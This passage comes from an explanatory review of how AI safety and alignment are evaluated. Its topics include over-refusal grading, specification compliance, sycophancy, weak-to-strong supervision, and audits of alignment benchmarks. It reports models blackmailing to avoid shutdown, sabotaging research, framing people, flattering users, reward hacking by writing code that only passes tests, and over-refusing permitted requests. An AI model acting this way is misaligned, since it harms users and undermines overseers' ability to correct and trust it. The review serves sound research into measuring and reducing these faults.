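The reward strongly favours partial help over a bare refusal. But Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety rules, and multiplying the scores doesn't guarantee that. In the last row, a minor violation earns slightly more than a response that breaks no rule. Whether this happens in practice depends on how sharply the safety score falls for minor violations.

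GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, declined to give the circuit details. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. XSTest would classify a response that only offers alternatives as a full refusal, the same as a one-line apology. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method, adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. Labels that record only whether the model refused or complied can't reflect that improvement either.

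OpenAI changed its rule along with its training method. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, the model was supposed to refuse any request that came too close to seeking instructions. Under the new one, the test is whether the response would make harm materially easier, so the model may now give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft. Refusing that request used to be correct and is now an over-refusal. Developers therefore can't compare refusal scores from before and after such a change unless they grade all the responses by the same rule.

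To test safe completion, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts on safety-related subjects and had each model answer every prompt four times. A language model graded each response as safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, so that the researchers could report results for each group. They admit that intent is partly subjective and that the grader tended to label some dual-use prompts malicious.

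Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, and two smaller models meant to differ only in their safety training. The second comparison is better evidence, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. The smaller model trained on safe completion was safer than its counterpart on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. They also report that, in both comparisons, safe completion made the remaining mistakes less severe and the models substantially more helpful.

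The helpfulness averages include only safe responses, so they can overstate the helpfulness of a model that responds safely only to the easiest prompts. Accuracy measured only on the questions a model answers has the same problem. In OpenAI's controlled test, this problem probably favoured the refusal-trained model on dual-use prompts, where more of its responses were unsafe, so it is unlikely to explain the reported gain from safe completion. Comparing helpfulness only on prompts that both models responded to safely would avoid the problem.

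### Grading against a written specification

Some developers publish specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describe how their models should behave. Evaluators can use these documents to grade partial help and many behaviours unrelated to refusal. *SpecEval* (2025) grades responses against one statement at a time. It gives a language model a statement from the specification, with examples of responses that follow it and responses that don't, and the model judges whether a new response complies.

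In the study's main test, each developer's model answered the prompts and then judged its own answers against that developer's specification. The highest- and lowest-scoring developers differed by nearly 20%. A model that judges its own answers may overlook its misreadings, but the results were similar when the researchers averaged the verdicts of three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The specifications also differ, and vague or undemanding rules are easier to follow. The scores therefore measure how far each developer falls short of its own specification, but they don't show which model behaves best.

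Judging all the models against one specification removes that difference, but it can penalise a model for behaviour its developer intended. *SpecEval* suggests that Anthropic's models may follow OpenAI's specification well in some respects and diverge from it in others, because the two companies emphasise different things. Anthropic may have intended those divergences.

Grading one statement at a time also fails when rules conflict. Suppose a specification requires the model to respect users' wishes about length and to warn them of serious danger. A user asks for a one-word answer on whether two medicines are safe together, but the safe answer depends on the dose. A one-word reply follows only the first rule and a reply with a warning follows only the second, so both score 50%, although the designers presumably want the warning. Evaluators need to know which rule takes priority and then grade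 the response as a whole. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing explicitly settles one such conflict. It allows general information on many sensitive subjects, but the model should refuse even that if a user states a clear intention to cause harm.

Graders can also disagree about what a single rule means. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three language models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The measured compliance rate could therefore range from 51.9% to 64.5%, depending on the grader.

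Each pair of graders agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses, which implies that all three agreed on only about 58%. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average agreement between two graders was 72%, and chance alone would give about 52%, so kappa is (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.42.

The researchers found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from carelessness. In one case, the graders disagreed about whether a response breaks the rule on factual accuracy if it deliberately leaves out relevant facts. In another, about loan-approval algorithms, they disagreed about whether the response needed a disclaimer.

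When graders disagree because the rule doesn't settle a case, a better grader can't resolve the disagreement. A majority vote would hide it behind a single score, but evaluators can report a range instead. If all the graders pass 50 of 100 responses, all fail 20 and split on the other 30, the rate of compliance with the rule is between 50% and 80%. The developer can narrow this range by deciding what the rule should require in the disputed cases and adding those decisions to the specification as examples. Until then, the developer hasn't stated an intended answer for those cases, so evaluators have no basis for calling the disputed responses errors.

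## Alignment tests where training labels and intended behaviour disagree

The refusal tests in the previous section work because people can usually recognise a harmful answer. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their designers intend, also test for faults that are harder to see, such as *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users to please them. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models on conversations in which a user works out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether the answer is right. In every training example the user is right and the model says so. A model could fit these examples by doing the arithmetic or by always agreeing with the user. To find out which it had learned, the researchers gave it wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18.

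The general problem is an argument in four steps:

1. Two rules can fit every training label.
2. Only cases in which the rules give different answers show which one a model learned.
3. Scoring those cases requires the intended answer from a source other than the training labels.
4. That answer is hardest to get where human judgement is weakest.

Each of the four claims is open to dispute. If all are true, developers can easily test whether a model flatters people about arithmetic, but not whether it misleads them about things nobody can check.

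### Falsehoods, coins and translators

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A model trained to predict text can do well in training by repeating what people write, which is usually but not always true. The best model tested in the paper answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Later models did better, but the questions and answers are public, so a high score may now partly reflect memorised answers.

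CoinRun is a simple video game in which a program earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

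The third form concerns reports instead of actions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises a distinction from Christiano and colleagues (2021). A *direct translator* reports what the model internally represents as true, and a *human simulator* reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Suppose a thief has stolen a diamond and tampered with the security camera, and the model has detected this. The direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is safe, because the judge would believe that from the footage. The two give the same answer whenever the judge is right.

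Broader training data can reduce this ambiguity. In CoinRun, adding a few training levels with the coin in other places made the program much more likely to collect the coin. But adding cases works only if somebody has thought of the rival rule and knows the correct answers, which is easy for coins and hard for the tampered camera. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules first, so a model may learn the intended rule if it is the simplest one that fits. However, the unintended rule can be simpler, as agreeing with the user is simpler than computing a divisor.

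Another objection is that researchers could look inside the model instead of constructing cases where the rules disagree. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. That is encouraging, but a method that seems to detect truth might instead detect what people would believe. To tell the two apart, researchers need statements whose truth they can establish some other way and that people get wrong.

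### Training on the test

A test that distinguishes between two rules can rule out only one alternative explanation for a model's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's own models. In one Anthropic test, a model reads in a fictional company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down, and also finds material it could use for blackmail. The intended behaviour is to accept the shutdown. A model could do so because it has learned to act ethically in general, or because it has learned to behave well in this kind of story.

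The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas, then tried a very different set, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Extra training data | Size (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
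| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with good reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, with good reasons | 3 million | About 1% |

Although the last two models scored about equally well, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in an older version of those audits. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar dilemmas. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider such training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much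 of it.

In the last step of preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the data's difference from the test does not fully explain why it worked. The quality of the reasons seems to matter at least as much as the choice of situation. The audits cover a limited set of faults, so a third rule could pass both the test and the audits and still fail elsewhere.

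Improving a test score doesn't always have this drawback. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods against ten alignment failures, and that the best methods also reduced failures on a benchmark the agents had not worked on, in audits with longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Developers therefore need to measure whether each improvement carries over, which they can do only if they keep some tests out of both training and the choice of method.

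### Withholding the true labels

The need for another source of answers looks less serious if researchers can study the problem where they already have the answers and pretend not to. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model standing in for a fallible human supervisor. The test has four steps:

1. Train a small, weak model on true labels.
2. Have it label new cases, some of them wrongly.
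3. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Score the student on true labels that the researchers withheld.

For comparison, they trained the larger model on true labels too, which gives a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

(student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's score).

If the weak model is right in 60% of cases, the student is right in 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the weak model and the ceiling, or 0.6 of the gap. A student that copied every weak label would be right in 60% of cases and recover nothing. But it would score 100% against the weak labels, while a student that was always right would score 60%.

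The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. With 1,000 test cases, chance can move a score of 72% by nearly 3 points either way. That changes the recovered gap by about 0.14 in the example, but would change it by about 0.7 if the ceiling were only 64%.

Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their supervisors. A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when an added method encouraged it to rely on its own confident answers. Ordinary training recovered much less performance when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Harris and colleagues point to another result from Burns and colleagues, that students recovered more after some extra training on task-related text without labels. This suggests that a student can correct its supervisor's errors when it already represents the relevant concept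 clearly.

How closely this resembles a case in which nobody knows the answer depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. A student can average out scattered mistakes, like those of the clerk who miskeys labels at random. It is more likely to learn mistakes that follow a pattern, such as treating asthma patients as low-risk because intensive care lowered their death rate. People's mistakes follow patterns, and these may be especially easy for a language model to imitate because it was trained on so much human writing. Burns and colleagues raise this concern. They also note that their students may have seen correct human answers to similar tasks in earlier training, which wouldn't exist for questions that people can't solve.

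A recovered gap of 0.6 on questions with known answers is reasonable evidence about a training method, but it doesn't measure how well the method works on questions without known answers. The recovered gap can't be calculated for those questions, because both the student's score and the ceiling require true labels. Researchers could make the test more realistic by using real human errors as the weak labels, on questions that specialists can settle.

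Later work has let AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a test of research judgement, one of its creators lists this search among research tasks with a clear metric. The creator says it is uncertain whether good judgement on such tasks carries over to tasks that are harder to check.

### Training on labels known to be flawed

Developers sometimes know what is wrong with their labels but can't afford better ones. *Inoculation prompting*, introduced in 2025, adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the flawed behaviour. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programming solutions that cheated to pass the supplied tests, using prompts that asked for code that works only on those tests. The model can then learn to cheat when asked, instead of cheating in general. To evaluate the model, they removed the instruction and measured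 how often it still cheated and how often it solved the problem properly. Across four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of ability.

Harris and colleagues take a related approach called *evaluation-conditioned training*. Each training example describes who is supposed to be judging the answer, such as a strongly conservative editor. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better judge than any in the training data.

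In their first experiment, all the training answers on political subjects were slanted, half towards progressive views and half towards conservative ones. They trained three versions of a small Llama model on the same answers: one with correct descriptions of the slant, one with the descriptions shuffled and one with no descriptions. They then asked each version for unbiased answers to 1,350 new pairs of questions, each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the two sides were treated even-handedly. The version trained with correct descriptions was even-handed 64.8% of the time, and the other two about 50%.

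Harris and colleagues warn that the judge may favour the style of the training answers, because a closely related Claude model wrote them. But all three versions learned from those answers, so this probably doesn't explain the 15-point difference. A bigger reservation is that the Llama model scored 82.0% before any of this training. The slanted data lowered its score by 32 points, and the descriptions restored 15 of them. A developer who had the choice would have done better not to use that data, although the original model also declined to answer more often.

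The second experiment had an exact answer key. A user offers an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. The reward depends on the judge's suggestibility, *s*:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's answer is right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User's answer is wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and one version of the model was given its value in the prompt. In the test, the prompt gave a suggestibility of zero. This version agreed with a wrong answer on 21.6% of problems, compared with 47.9% for a version trained without the values, and its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. Its results are averages over nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to respond to the stated value, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

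This test is milder than it sounds, because the model only had to extend a pattern in its training. When the user is wrong, telling the truth gets a higher reward than agreeing whenever *s* is below 1. About half the training range therefore already rewarded honesty, and the prompt showed the model which half. In the political experiment, by contrast, no training answer was unbiased.

Both methods require the developer to know the flaw well enough to describe it. They help with a judge known to like flattery, but not with a mistake nobody has noticed. Harris and colleagues call their experiments proofs of concept and have not compared their method directly with inoculation prompting.

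### Doing without an answer key

Evaluators without an answer key can also look for contradictions between models. If two models give different yes-or-no verdicts on the same answer, one of them is wrong. Two judges that disagree on 30 of 100 answers have made at least 30 errors between them, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) develops this idea for multiple-choice grading in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. He notes that disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, and that both judges may be wrong even when they agree. If the judges disagree with a supposed answer key, the key may be wrong.

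Some developers train a model towards its own consistent answers. For example, they might have it produce several answers and train it on the one it is most confident in. Africa and Mani tested seven such methods on 108 models they had deliberately given faults. The methods usually reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), and the best did so in 80% of runs. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, with sycophancy falling in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

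Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers provably makes a fault more common if better-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and rarer if they are less likely to. For example, if 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic, keeping the best-scoring of three raises the rate to 78% when sycophantic answers always score higher than the others, and lowers it to 6% when they always score lower. In the experiments, selection contributed to the rise in sycophancy, but the other faults fell largely because the model was trained on its own answers, which reduced them even without selection.

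The researchers could see all this because they knew the right answer to every arithmetic problem. If they had measured only consistency, the sycophantic models might have seemed to be improving. Consistency checks help find errors, but evaluators still need an independent source of correct answers.

### Mistakes in alignment benchmarks

Even when a benchmark has an answer key, its labels may not record the fault it is named after. In *Just Ask Jev* (September 2026), Guo, Deng and colleagues tested whether a commercial model called Jev can detect ten kinds of alignment failure. They used 44 benchmarks, with most of the labels supplied by software rules or language models. They had firm grounds to trust only 11 of the 44 sets of labels, where either a rule compares the output with a known answer or someone has checked the scorer against human judgements. They changed their assessment of eight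 other sets after examining cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the label.

| Benchmark | Fault it is meant to measure | What the audit found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SycophancyEval, answers | Deferring to the user's suggestion | The label records whether the answer is correct |
| SycophancyEval, feedback | Flattering the user's work | The judge applies its "no criticism" rule inconsistently |
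| Open-Prompt-Injection | Obeying instructions planted in a text | The label records how accurately the model does the planted task |
| AbstentionBench | Answering when it should abstain | Two judges with the same instructions hardly agree beyond chance |
| MACHIAVELLI, four versions | Choosing harmful or power-seeking actions | The label depends on consequences that Jev was not shown |

The first defect is that the label counts wrong answers as sycophancy even when the model simply doesn't know the answer. This is easy to miss because a sycophantic model often does give wrong answers. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 30 of 100 questions and gives in to the user's wrong suggestion on another 10. The label counts 40 failures, so teaching the model those 30 facts would cut its measured sycophancy by three-quarters without making it any less deferential. Guo and colleagues confirmed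 the defect by showing Jev the true answers. Jev's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.94 on the official label, but fell from 0.71 to 0.29 on a label that recorded whether the model had moved towards the user's suggestion.

The problems in the other rows vary in seriousness. The MACHIAVELLI labels may be good for scoring a model that plays the game, and are a problem only for a detector that has no access to the consequences. For AbstentionBench, the kappa between the two judges was 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement. But the sample contained very few abstentions, and kappa can be close to zero in such samples even when raw agreement is high. For example, two judges who each find five abstentions among 100 responses, with none in common, agree on 90% of the responses and have a kappa slightly below zero. The AbstentionBench result therefore shows that the judges don't identify the same abstentions,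 though they may still agree on most responses.

This audit started from disagreements between Jev and the labels, so it probably missed errors they share. Jev's median AUROC was 0.95 on benchmarks with unchecked labels, which mostly came from language models, and 0.87 on benchmarks with checked labels. The unchecked benchmarks may be easier, but Jev may also score higher on them because it makes the same mistakes as the models that labelled them.

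The defects also matter for the project in which AI agents developed training methods to address ten failures, because Guo and colleagues took their benchmarks from its test suites. Some of that project's measured gains could therefore be on the wrong quantity, so its separate audits matter more than its benchmark scores.

### When experts supply the answers

For some questions, expert opinion is the best available answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by a model. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the experts preferred.

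Each label comes from only one researcher, who was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared these labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. Agreement was 77% overall and 83% on the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time.

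Even a model that always picked the better proposal would therefore not score 100%. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and that the researcher whose judgement produced the label and the one checking it are each right with probability *q*, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 77% means *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77, which gives *q* of about 0.87. The model would then score about 87%, or less if researchers share mistaken beliefs.

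The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 percentage points, so a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60% and the worst about 40%, almost exactly as observed. The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues report that every model except Fable 5 scored within two standard deviations of chance. A score somewhat below 50% may therefore be due to chance, and we can learn very little from the models' ranking.

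Fable 5 seems to have done worse than chance on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question. It scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, so given its overall score, it must have got only about 4 of the 18 right. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The model could see the question in these pairs. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' scores on these pairs rose by 17 points. Here the models were judging by a different standard from the experts', which is a different fault from being unable to judge. We should be careful with a pattern found afterwards in 18 pairs, but hiding the question tests this explanation directly, and the result supports it.

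The experts also disagreed with one another. In recordings of their discussions, 17% of disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal, 9% from not knowing about earlier work, 23% from different expectations about how the research would turn out, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. A second reading can correct the mistakes, and later research might show which expectations were right, but nothing in the proposals will settle how much novelty should count.

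In the discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. One of the creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Both points seem right, and they weaken any claim that models have worse research judgement than people in general. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but it measures skill at predicting quick, confident expert opinions.

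Scoring a model against outcomes can give very different results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores how well a model designs experiments by what the experiments achieve. Each of its eight research tasks has a fixed problem and a budget of computing time. The model under test decides what to try, and a separate AI agent does the programming. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

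The two tests are compatible because *TasteVal* covers the design of experiments with measurable results, while *TASTE* covers the choice of problem and approach in a field where results are hard to measure. If the evaluators had scored Opus 5.5 by how often it picked the same experiment as the experts, it would have lost points for the choices that made it faster. Disagreement with experts counts strongly against a model only when there is separate evidence that the experts are right about that kind of question.

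For safety research, such evidence would be expensive, and some of it may not exist for years because many proposals concern risks from future systems. A laboratory could still fund both proposals in a few disputed pairs and compare the results. Besides asking the experts which proposal they prefer, it could ask them for predictions it can check, such as whether a technique will work on a second model.
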